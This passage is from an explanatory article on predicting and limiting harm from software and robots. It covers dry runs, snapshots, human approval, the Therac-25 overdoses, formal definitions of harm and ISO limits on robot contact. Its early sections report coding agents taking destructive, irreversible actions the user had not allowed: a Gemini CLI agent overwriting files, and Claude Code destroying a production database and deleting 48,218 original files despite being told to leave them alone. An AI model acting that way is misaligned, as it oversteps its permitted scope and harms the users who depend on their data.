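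Sometimes the missing check is even simpler. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a user's report from July 2025 that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. The agent then tried to move the user's files into it one by one, overwriting all but one of them. Some move commands treat the name of a missing folder as a new name for the file, so each file replaces the previous one. Listing the folder's contents first would have shown that the folder didn't exist. This is the "confront" repair, because a move overwrites a file only under a condition that the agent can check.

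### Trying a command out first

Many programs offer a dry run, which lists the changes a command would make without making them. Terraform, a tool that creates and removes networks and databases, has one command that prints a plan and another that carries it out. The plan is a prediction, but Terraform computes it from its own records of the system rather than from a description in English. The plan can be wrong if those records are wrong or if something changes before the real run.

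A forecast of what a command will do also has to reach somebody who reads it. In early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website with the help of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, his account of the incident, describes how a Terraform command from the agent destroyed the system behind his online courses. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to confuse what was real with what was safe to delete. Commenters in a Hacker News thread by dsr12 (2026), *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, pointed to Grigorev's admission that he had let the agent run the plan and then carry it out, instead of reviewing the plan himself.

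An agent can also run a command on an isolated copy of the system and inspect the result. This is Turing's method of having one machine imitate another, and it doesn't require a list of each command's effects. But the copy has to match the original in whatever affects the result, and the command must not be able to reach the original from the copy.

In September 2026, a developer described on Reddit how he lost files because his copy failed the second requirement. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. His test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case his working files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 of the originals.

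The agent's cleanup script had a safeguard for linked folders, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that it protected only the top level, so the script deleted what was in the folders below. Both articles rely on a single post that has since disappeared, so the details are less certain than in the PocketOS case, where the customer and the host both described the deletion.

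Even a perfectly isolated copy leaves out whatever can't be copied. An engineer can duplicate a database, but not the customers using it or another company's servers. Engineers usually simulate those parts instead, and a simulation can be wrong in the same ways as any other description.

### Snapshots and undo

With a snapshot, the agent doesn't have to foresee the damage, because a person can restore the system to its state when the snapshot was made. But any changes since then are lost, and restoring works only if the command doesn't delete the snapshot too. Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, so the backups seemed to disappear with it. Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. Tom's Hardware reports that Grigorev's recovery snapshots were also deleted, though he later got his database back. The developer on Reddit lost his Git history along with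 his files.

Undo works by delaying the permanent step. When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours. Deletion requests sent directly by a program, like the agent's, had no such delay. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered PocketOS's data and has since extended the delay to these requests.

Somebody still has to notice the mistake within 48 hours. That is easy when the mistake stops a business from working, but harder when an agent deletes a file that nobody opens until the end of the year. A delay can also defeat the purpose of a command. If Weld and Etzioni's agent moved files into a recycle bin on the same disk, the user could get them back, but the disk would be just as full.

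Besides dont-disturb, Weld and Etzioni defined a "restore" constraint, which allows an agent to change something temporarily as long as it undoes the change by the end. An agent might decompress old mail files to search them and then compress them again. They noted that undoing changes is often easy on computers because most actions have an opposite. Orders take priority over restore constraints, so the agent may leave a change in place if the task requires it.

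### Asking a person first

Requiring human approval lets someone who may know more than the agent predict what a command will do. Crane would probably have known that his customers were using the volume. He wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. Railway's own agent lists destructive changes for the user to review before any take effect.

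Approval works only if the person understands the request and has time to consider it. Most people would learn very little from "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" A useful question would include the name of the service using the volume and the date of the latest separate backup, so a program has to look them up.

Frequent questions also make people careless. Weld and Etzioni predicted that users would find software "extremely annoying" if it did too much to protect them from their own mistakes, for example by asking whether they really want to delete all their files. If an agent asks before each of several hundred commands, the user will probably approve them all quickly. Asking only about commands that are hard to undo makes more sense, but somebody first has to decide which commands those are.

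### Effects that nobody can take back

Snapshots and undo restore what is stored on a computer, but some commands also have effects elsewhere. If an agent sends an email by mistake, restoring the sender's computer doesn't remove the message from the recipient's inbox. The restored computer may even send the message again, because it has no record of sending it. Some mail programs let users cancel a message for a few seconds, but only because the program waits that long before sending it. Similarly, changing a leaked password can stop people from using it, but they have still seen it.

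The time people lose to a deletion is also permanent, even if the data is recovered. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

Machines that move have the same problem. Restoring a robot controller's memory to its state a minute earlier doesn't move the arm back. The controller may then have the wrong position recorded for the arm, which makes the next movement more dangerous. An operator can send the arm back to its starting point with another command, but this won't heal a hand that the arm has crushed. A dry run, a simulation or a person's approval can prevent such an injury only if it comes before the arm moves.

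## Why is injury harder to predict than a crash?

An injury is harder to predict than a crash because it depends on people and conditions outside the machine. To predict a crash, a checker needs the program, its input and the rules of the processor, all of which engineers can write down exactly. To predict whether a robot arm will break somebody's wrist, it also needs the wrist's position, the arm's actual speed and the force the bone can bear. A machine can also injure someone without recording anything unusual, whereas the operating system detects a crash when it happens.

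Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, massively overdosed six people, at least three of whom died, as Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices*.

### The counter that returned to zero

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the fault behind an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The Therac-25 produced a beam of electrons, which it could use directly or turn into X-rays with a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It could also move a mirror there, for a light that helped the operator position the patient. The beam was never supposed to come on with the mirror in place, because nothing would spread or weaken it properly.

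When the patient was in place, the operator pressed a "set" button to move the equipment into position for treatment. Two routines running at the same time were supposed to make sure that it had got there. In simplified form:

```
Set-Up Test:
    repeat:
        Class3 = Class3 + 1
        if F$mal is 0: go on to treatment

Housekeeper, running at the same time:
    if Class3 is not 0:
        check the equipment's position
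        record any fault in F$mal
```

A nonzero value of Class3 meant that the position still needed checking. The program could have set Class3 to any fixed nonzero number, but it added 1 on each pass through Set-Up Test. Class3 occupied one byte, which holds whole numbers only up to 255, so it returned to 0 on every 256th pass. Set-Up Test ran several hundred times while the operator prepared the machine.

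At Yakima, the operator pressed "set" exactly when Class3 was 0. Housekeeper skipped the check, F$mal showed no fault, and the machine fired its full beam with the mirror in the way. According to University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*, the patient was due 86 rads that day (the rad is an old unit of absorbed radiation). He felt burning in his chest and died of complications in April. The manufacturer, AECL, corrected the program by storing a fixed number in Class3 on each pass.

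The program had not crashed, and a perfect crash detector would have reported it free of crashes. To find the fault, a verifier would have needed a specification that covered the equipment, such as "the beam is never on while the mirror is in its path". Even that specification would not have been enough to predict an injury, because the same error would have injured nobody if the treatment table had been empty.

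The machine's own readings could also be badly wrong. In March 1986, a different fault gave a man in Tyler, Texas, a dose that later simulations put at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180. The console showed that he had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She couldn't see or hear him from outside the treatment room because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she pressed the key to continue, and he felt a second shock. A physician suspected only an electric shock, and the hospital kept using the machine that day. The man died five months later.

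### Why the Therac-20 only blew fuses

The operator at Tyler had typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time one part of the program ignored corrections. Another part registered the change and positioned the equipment for electrons. The other settings stayed on X-rays, and nothing checked whether they matched the equipment's position.

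Leveson and Turner report that the older Therac-20 contained the same programming mistake as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that certain sequences of corrections triggered the fault. No patient was in danger, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and kept it from turning on. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for this protection.

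The mistake behind the Tyler accidents could kill a patient on the Therac-25 but was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, which had protective circuits, so nobody could have determined the danger from the program alone. This comparison does not apply to the counter fault at Yakima. AECL had also reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, but their record of safe use was weak evidence because the circuits had been hiding the consequences of mistakes.

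In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective after thirty years, Leveson writes that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. Such a backup protects people less reliably if the same mistake can disable both it and the machine's normal controls.

### What counts as physical harm?

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the international standard for machinery, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", and a draft of its next edition (2025) keeps this wording. This definition covers both a crushed hand and hearing loss from years of noise. It excludes damage to property, which the more general definition quoted in IADC's *Harm* includes.

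The machinery standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A spinning blade is a hazard even when nobody is near it. The definition of harm concerns only the person's condition, so it doesn't matter who caused the injury or what would have happened otherwise.

Many philosophers define harm by a comparison instead. On their view, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. Whoever asks the question chooses a default action, such as giving no treatment, and assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how well off it leaves the person. The harm is then the average of

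```
max(0, utility after the default action − utility after the actual action)
```

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%. But treatment 1 kills no one who would have lived without it, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of the patients who would have recovered untreated, or 10% of all patients. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, its harm is 0.1.

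Survival statistics alone cannot reveal this difference. More generally, Richens and colleagues consider AI systems whose objectives depend only on what happens, not on what would have happened otherwise. They prove that, under mild conditions, every such objective can lead a system to choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its surroundings, even if its developers retrain it. To avoid this, the system needs a causal model, a description of how actions produce outcomes.

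In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it leaves her below the default utility and if choosing it over some alternative caused her to get this outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, they change the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to a worse outcome.

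### An incision, a fall and an injury that was coming anyway

Suppose a surgical robot cuts open a patient's abdomen to remove an infected appendix. Suppose also that perfect health has a utility of 1, recovery with a scar 0.9, and an untreated infection 0.2. Under the machinery standard's definition, the cut is harm because it is an injury, even though the patient agreed to it.

With no operation as the default, the formula gives max(0, 0.2 − 0.9) = 0, so the robot has done no harm. If the default is an operation by a better surgeon who would have left the patient at 0.95, the harm is 0.05. Under the default-utility definition, the same cut can count as harmful if the default is perfect health, because the patient would have no scar if the infection were still gone but the cut had not been made. But this isn't strict harm, because she would really have been much worse off without the operation.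 Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict about a self-driving car that steers into a fence, slightly injuring its driver, to avoid a worse collision.

In the second case, a robot fails to catch a person who slips and breaks a hip. The broken hip is harm by the machinery standard's definition, but that doesn't settle whether the robot caused it. Richens and colleagues would ask what the robot should do by default. A warehouse robot with no duty to catch people has performed its default action, so its harm is 0. A care robot whose job is to steady patients should catch them by default, so its harm is how much better off the patient would have been if caught.

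A default utility works less well for the warehouse robot. If people should normally be uninjured, the robot's failure to catch the person counts as harm, because a catch would have prevented the broken hip. Lowering the default to "has a broken hip" means the robot no longer counts as causing harm, but neither does whoever spilled oil on the floor. Richens and colleagues make this objection using the example of a man who is robbed but would have been safe if a friend had given him her golf clubs.

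The choice of default action can also change whether an act counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug that gives the patient a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Neither would a robot that broke someone's wrist while following its approved path, if that path were the default. Richens and colleagues would choose a different default here, such as no treatment, but then whether the doctor did harm depends on how somebody frames the question.

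Finally, suppose a robot arm crushes a worker's hand a moment before a falling crate would have. The machinery standard's definition counts this as harm, but a simple comparison with what would have happened without the arm does not, because the crate would have crushed the hand anyway. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by holding fixed the fact that the crate did not crush the hand. Without the arm, the hand would then have been unhurt, so the arm did harm. Their definition includes this step, whereas Richens and colleagues apply it only when the question calls for it.

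Applying the step automatically can lead to blaming the wrong person. In one counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A rescue attempt would have failed, because a second sharpshooter would have fired instead. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, the officer counts as a cause of the death.

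The machinery standard's definition is easier to use for a robot that has to decide before it moves, because it only requires a forecast of what will happen to the person's body. The comparative definitions also require a forecast of what would happen otherwise, which no sensor can check afterwards. They are most useful when every option injures somebody, as in surgery. The theorem that no algorithm can recognise harm in every possible program applies to all of these definitions.

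### Programs that control continuous motion

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as harm, a checker still has to predict motion. A controller works in separate steps, but the arm moves continuously between them. Engineers model the combination as a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, such as "moving", "braking" and "stopped". In each mode, equations describe how quantities such as position and speed change, and rules specify when the system switches to another mode.

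If a robot arm moves towards a stationary hand at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second per second, it needs 1<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 2), or 0.25 metres, to stop. The controller measures the distance to the hand every 0.1 seconds, so the arm can travel another 0.1 metres before the next reading. If the program brakes at any reading of 0.35 metres or less, the arm stops without hitting the hand. With a threshold of 0.3 metres, the arm would keep moving after a reading of 0.31 metres and be 0.21 metres from the hand at the next reading, too close to stop in time.

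Determining whether the arm can hit the hand is a reachability problem, that is, whether a system can ever get from its starting state to a particular bad state. No algorithm can solve every such problem for hybrid automata, even if every quantity changes at a constant rate in each mode.

The proof represents a whole number n as a distance of 1/2<sup>n</sup> metres. To add 1 to n, the system halves the distance. It lets the original distance, x, fall at 2 metres per second until it reaches 0, while another distance, y, rises from 0 at 1 metre per second. If x starts at 0.5, it takes 0.25 seconds to reach 0, and y is then 0.25. Swapping the two speeds doubles the distance, which subtracts 1 from n. The system tests whether n is 0 by checking whether the distance is exactly 1 metre.

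Two stored numbers and these three operations are enough to carry out any computation, by a standard result in computability theory. A hybrid automaton can therefore simulate any Turing machine and move an arm into somebody's hand if that machine halts, so reachability is at least as hard as the halting problem.

This construction can represent any whole number as a single distance, so its electronic memory doesn't need to grow. But the distance must be perfectly precise. After 30 additions, a distance of 1 metre shrinks to about a billionth of a metre, which no ordinary robot could measure.

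Reachability is decidable for more restricted systems. Suppose all the quantities are clocks that run at the same speed, and the system can only reset them to 0 or compare them with whole numbers of seconds. If the largest number in any rule is 10, a checker needs to know only three things:

- how many whole seconds each clock shows, up to 10;
- which clocks show an exact whole number;
- in what order the others will reach their next whole second.

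The number of combinations is finite, so the checker can follow all of them, just as it could follow every state of a computer with finite memory.

Other constant speeds are possible, provided that the system resets a quantity whenever its speed changes. A joint that turns at 3 degrees per second is a clock in different units. The speed can also be uncertain within a fixed range. The reset requirement rules out the halving trick, which depends on y keeping its value when it stops rising and begins to fall. It also rules out an ordinary robot arm, whose position doesn't jump to a preset value when the arm starts braking.

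### Answers within a numerical tolerance

A checker can still give useful answers about such an arm if it allows a small numerical error and considers only a limited stretch of motion. An engineer might limit the check to 10 seconds and 20 changes of mode, and set a minimum and maximum for every quantity. The checker must then determine whether any combination of values within these limits makes the gap between arm and hand 0.

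The checker may still be unable to give an exact answer. It can show that a gap exists by computing the smallest gap until it finds a digit that isn't 0. But if the first thousand decimal places are all 0, the next one might not be, so computing more digits can never show that the gap is exactly 0.

So the engineer chooses a tolerance, such as 1 millimetre. For each sequence of modes, the checker divides the possible values into small boxes and uses interval arithmetic, as in program verification, to compute a range that contains every gap the box allows. If the range excludes 0, contact is impossible there and the checker discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again, until the range is narrower than 1 millimetre. If the range still includes 0 at that point, every set of values in the box brings the arm within 1 millimetre of the hand. The checker also allows a small error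 in each rule for changing modes, and handles it the same way. The splitting always ends because all the quantities are bounded and the gap changes continuously with them.

The checker gives one of two answers. "No contact" means that, within the chosen limits, the arm in the model cannot touch the hand. "Contact within 1 millimetre" means that it can touch the hand if the conditions are loosened by that amount. If the arm misses by half a millimetre, either answer is allowed. A smaller tolerance may settle such a case, but it can never confirm an exact touch. This matters little for safety, because nobody knows the position of a hand to half a millimetre.

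The calculation can be enormous. An arm with six joints has six positions and six speeds, and dividing the range of each into 100 parts gives 10<sup>24</sup> boxes, so the checker has to discard large boxes early. The answer also doesn't rule out contact after the first 10 seconds, and the tolerance covers errors in the calculation but not a wrong braking rate in the model.

### Smith's argument about models

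On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Officials doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the station's program correct would not have prevented this. Programmers first form a model of the problem, which includes some features of the world and leaves out the rest. At Thule, they had left out the moon. They write both the program and its specification in terms of that model, so a proof can show that a system which obeys the program will satisfy the specification, but not that the model fits the world.

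Smith therefore wants computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because a proof compares two descriptions that people have written, and either can be wrong. In his example, a program must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but isn't what anyone wanted. Adding conditions helps only with failures somebody has thought of. A buyer ordering a refrigerator can specify its temperature, price and size, but is unlikely to add that it must not fling objects out when the door opens.

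The same goes for a simulation. If its author forgot the moon, the simulated moon never rises.

Smith wrote that people could verify programs of up to a few hundred lines. The seL4 kernel's proof now covers thousands, but a longer proof doesn't connect the model to the world any better. Somebody could have proved that the Therac-25's beam stays off whenever F$mal records a fault, and the proof would have been sound. But the patient at Yakima was injured when F$mal recorded no fault and the equipment was in the wrong place.

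### Stating, measuring and monitoring assumptions

Engineers can accept this argument and reply that a proof shows them which facts about the world to check, as the seL4 team's list of assumptions does. Smith agrees that people have to make their model explicit to prepare a proof, and that they often discover mistakes while doing so.

Engineers can measure an assumption once it is explicit. The proof about the robot arm assumes that the arm brakes at 2 metres per second per second. An engineer can test the arm with its heaviest load and worn brakes, then base the proof on a figure lower than the worst result. Measurement matters because a stated figure can be worthless. In September 1985, AECL told the hospital in Yakima that modifications to its Therac-25 had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". The machine overdosed a patient there within four months, and Leveson and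 Turner report that the hospital's staff had trusted this claim when they ruled out a malfunction.

Conditions can also change after the tests, so a runtime monitor has to check some assumptions while the robot works. The controller can compare the arm's actual braking with the prediction and slow the arm if they differ. Smith describes an industrial robot that uses cameras or force sensors to check whether its model of a wheel was accurate.

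These methods work best for assumptions that somebody has written down, and nobody at Thule had written "the moon will not reflect our radar". But a monitor can sometimes catch a problem whose cause nobody foresaw. The Therac-20's circuits checked the beam itself, so they could keep it off without any information about typing mistakes. At Thule, people compared the warning with what they knew about where Khrushchev was.

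The reply is therefore stronger for a robot arm than for a missile-warning system. Engineers can test an arm where it will work, keep people away during the first trials and correct the model after small errors. Smith points out that learning from feedback requires "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes", and nobody can safely rehearse a nuclear war. Even with an arm, a force sensor detects a hand only after contact, so it can prevent a serious injury only if the arm is moving slowly enough to stop in time.

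## How do robot safety standards limit injury without predicting every instruction?

Robot safety standards limit how close a moving robot may come to a person, or how hard it may hit one, whichever instruction caused the movement. A safety system measures quantities such as the arm's speed and slows or stops the arm at the limit. The system doesn't have to determine whether the arm is reaching for a bolt or moving because of a mistake in its program.

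Somebody still has to predict the worst that can happen in a particular workplace, but only once, before the robot starts work. After that, protection from injury depends on the safety system. ISO called the system's integrity "of major importance" in its 2016 guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for this kind of protection, and the software contained mistakes.

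### Risk assessment and the order of remedies

Engineers start with a risk assessment. For each hazard, they estimate how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and how likely someone is to get out of the way in time.

Suppose a robot arm puts steel plates into a tray beside a worker. A plate could break her finger against the edge of the tray, and her hand is near the tray every few seconds. She can usually pull her hand away if the arm moves at 0.1 metres per second, but not if it moves at 2 metres per second. Slowing the arm makes the injury easier to avoid and less severe, while moving the tray out of her reach reduces her exposure.

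*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* points out that these estimates apply only to one installation. The same arm might be fairly harmless with a suction cup and lethal with a drill.

If the risk is too high, the engineers first try to change the design, for example by choosing a lighter arm or widening a gap that could trap a hand. They then add guards, such as a fence or a light curtain that stops the robot when somebody breaks its beam. Warnings and training come last because, unlike a design change such as rounding a corner, they work only if people remember and follow them every time.

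Each remedy needs its own assessment because it can create a new hazard. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes the 1984 death of a die-casting operator whom a hydraulic robot trapped against a steel safety bar. He had 15 years' experience and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

### What ISO 10218 took over in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete system, including its tools and surroundings. Until ISO revised both parts in 2025, most of the detailed guidance on sharing a workspace with a robot was in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It describes four ways of working:

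- the robot stops while a person is in the shared space;
- the person guides the robot by hand;
- the robot keeps a safe distance and slows or stops as the person approaches;
- the robot may touch the person, but only below certain limits of force and pressure.

According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new Part 1 includes safety requirements for robots intended for such work. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that robots in one of two new classes can exert. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that Part 2 incorporated the contact limits in its Annex M. Their values are unchanged, although ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected them to evolve.

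The new Part 2 also drops the term "collaborative robot", because buyers might assume that a machine sold under that name is safe for any use. Engineers can now use "collaborative" only for an application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place.

### How far away must a moving robot stay?

Under the third method, the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, analyse the rule for the minimum distance, which adds up everything that can close the gap:

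```
S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r
```

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot needs another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

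| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Braking distance, B | measured | 0.15 m |
| Total before allowances | | 0.89 m |

The last three terms are allowances. C is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

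Most of the 0.89 metres comes from the person's movement, so a short stopping time matters more than a short braking distance. If the robot slows to half its speed and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.15 seconds and 0.0375 metres, and the total falls to about 0.49 metres. So a robot can keep working as someone approaches, as long as it slows down early enough.

The rule requires a prediction about people, because somebody has to choose v_h, but it contains nothing about the robot's program. According to CSA Group's description, *ISO 13855:2010* supplies approach speeds for walking and arm movements but leaves out running, jumping and falling. A person running at 3 metres per second from 0.89 metres away would reach the robot in our example after about 0.23 seconds, when the robot would still be moving at more than half its original speed.

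### How fast may a robot touch someone?

The fourth method allows contact, so the limit must be based on what a body can tolerate. ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses joined by a spring. The masses represent the moving part of the robot and the part of the body that recoils, and the spring represents the flesh the robot presses in.

When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. The force is greatest at that moment. By conservation of momentum, the energy that has gone into the spring is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before contact and μ is the combined effective mass:

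```
μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)
```

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

```
v = F / sqrt(μ × k)
```

For the chest, the specification gives a maximum force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. It estimates the robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load therefore has an estimated effective mass of 10 kilograms.

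The combined mass is (10 × 40) / 50, or 8 kilograms. The stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, so the highest permitted speed is 140 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.31 metres per second. At that speed, the arm would press the chest in by 5.6 millimetres.

That figure applies when the robot could clamp the person against something. If the person can recoil and the contact lasts less than half a second, the specification doubles the permitted force for most of the body, and the speed doubles to 0.63 metres per second. The permitted force does not double for the face, forehead or skull.

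A robot that can't tell which part of the body it might hit has to use the strictest speed limit. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no gripper or load attached. Averaged over many positions and directions, the limit was 1.55 metres per second for hitting a chest that is free to recoil, but only 0.22 for hitting a face. With no information about the person, and using the specification's estimate of the arm's mass, the limit was about 0.10 metres per second everywhere.

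Most factories accept slower work from the robot. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the robot's speed is usually constant and set for the worst collision possible at that workplace. Cameras that locate people could let the robot speed up when nobody is near, but the cameras would then become part of the safety system.

### Pain experiments behind the limits

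Most of the limits come from a University of Mainz study completed in 2014. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the pressure until the subjects first felt pain. Earlier recommendations from German accident insurers provided more measurements, along with criteria for forces that carry a low risk of minor injury.

ISO's definition of harm requires injury, and pain is a cautious substitute for it. Zanella and colleagues note that people feel pain before they suffer even a mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. Researchers can't easily measure the threshold of mild injury because most of their data come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which show when bones break but not when a living person begins to bruise.

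The main weakness of these limits is that the experiments behind them measured only slow pressure. The limits for sudden impacts come from doubling those results. Later experiments have used controlled impacts, and Zanella and colleagues argue that their results suit moving robots better. The specification includes a caveat that its limits rest on little data.

Other critics object to the calculation of the permitted speed, which estimates the mass a person feels in a collision as half the robot's mass. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that this estimate leads to forces above the limits when the robot is heavy. Zanella and colleagues describe it as often too cautious, because the mass a person feels depends on the arm's position and the direction of the blow. In some positions that mass is higher than the estimate, so the permitted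 speed is too high.

In some cases the rule is clearly stricter than it needs to be. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured collisions with robots covered in a padded, touch-sensitive skin. It found that a UR10e arm could move at 0.45 metres per second without exceeding the force limit if the skin triggered an emergency stop. The specification allowed only 0.13 metres per second, because its formula has no term for padding or for a robot that stops on contact.

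These criticisms mostly concern the numbers, which better experiments can correct. A harder problem is that the formula describes a single collision, so it doesn't cover a worker who strains a shoulder from guiding the robot's arm by hand all day.

### A knife, a heavy load and a child

The force limit does not make a knife safe, because a blade concentrates the force on a small area. If an arm presses on a chest with 140 newtons over one square centimetre, the pressure is 140 newtons per square centimetre. A blade edge one centimetre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide has a hundredth of that area, so the same force produces 14,000 newtons per square centimetre. Returning to the original pressure would require reducing the force to 1.4 newtons and the arm's speed to about 3 millimetres per second.

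ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force, so it doesn't permit the faster movement. But no useful robot could work at 3 millimetres per second, and the formula treats the body as a spring, which poorly describes skin being cut. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the robot-safety specialist Nelson Shea concludes that even a weak, force-limited robot needs a proper guard if it handles a knife. Whoever does the risk assessment has to identify this case before anyone applies the formula.

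The formula can set a dangerously high speed limit when an arm carries a heavy load. Suppose an arm with 200 kilograms of moving parts carries 100 kilograms, which gives it an effective mass of 200 kilograms. The formula limits it to 0.15 metres per second against a clamped chest, about half the speed allowed for the much lighter arm. But the formula assumes that the body has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and can move away, which a clamped person can't do.

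Zanella and colleagues propose treating a clamped body as immovable, so that μ equals the robot's whole effective mass. The limit then drops to 0.06 metres per second for the heavy arm, but only from 0.31 to 0.28 for the 10-kilogram arm. Neither version covers a load dropped on somebody's foot, so engineers have to address that separately, for example with a gripper that stays closed when it loses power.

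All the subjects at Mainz were adults, so the evidence doesn't cover children. Children are also more likely to run. An arm that passes at the height of an adult's chest may be level with a child's face, where the Panda's permitted speed is about a seventh of its limit for the chest.

ISO 10218 is a standard for workplaces. ISO's (2025) description of Part 2 lists public access as a special case, along with loads of molten metal or acid. A factory can keep children out, which is a much better way to protect them than trying to calculate a speed at which a robot could safely hit them.

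### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Almost every industrial robot has an emergency stop, because cutting the power to the motors normally makes an arm safe. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, so cutting its power may make it fall over. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

The specification's contact limits allow a collision to put about 1.6 joules into a chest that can recoil. An 80-kilogram robot releases about 700 joules if its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres. If even 1% of that energy went into a person's chest, it would be more than four times the limit.

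Manufacturers are trying to make robots' falls safer. An 80-kilogram model from Neura Robotics first tries to recover its balance and, according to the company's founder, collapses onto itself if it can't. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner.

Kneeling early makes sense under the separation rule, because a robot that can't simply switch off takes longer to become safe. If the robot needs 2 seconds to kneel and 0.1 seconds to react, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.4 metres in that time. It therefore has to detect people from much farther away than a fixed arm does, which is difficult at a corner.

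ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for this problem. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, described it in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The committee had trouble agreeing on what counts as a humanoid, so the standard covers any industrial mobile robot that needs power to stay upright, including four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

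Manufacturers of humanoid and legged robots have little to follow until safety standards for these machines are published. *Robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, September 2026) reported on a guide to five ISO documents on their safety, none of which had been published when the guide was written. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports on a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. But those tests measure how well a robot performs, and a robot that climbs stairs well can still fall on someone when its battery fails.

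### The EU Machinery Regulation

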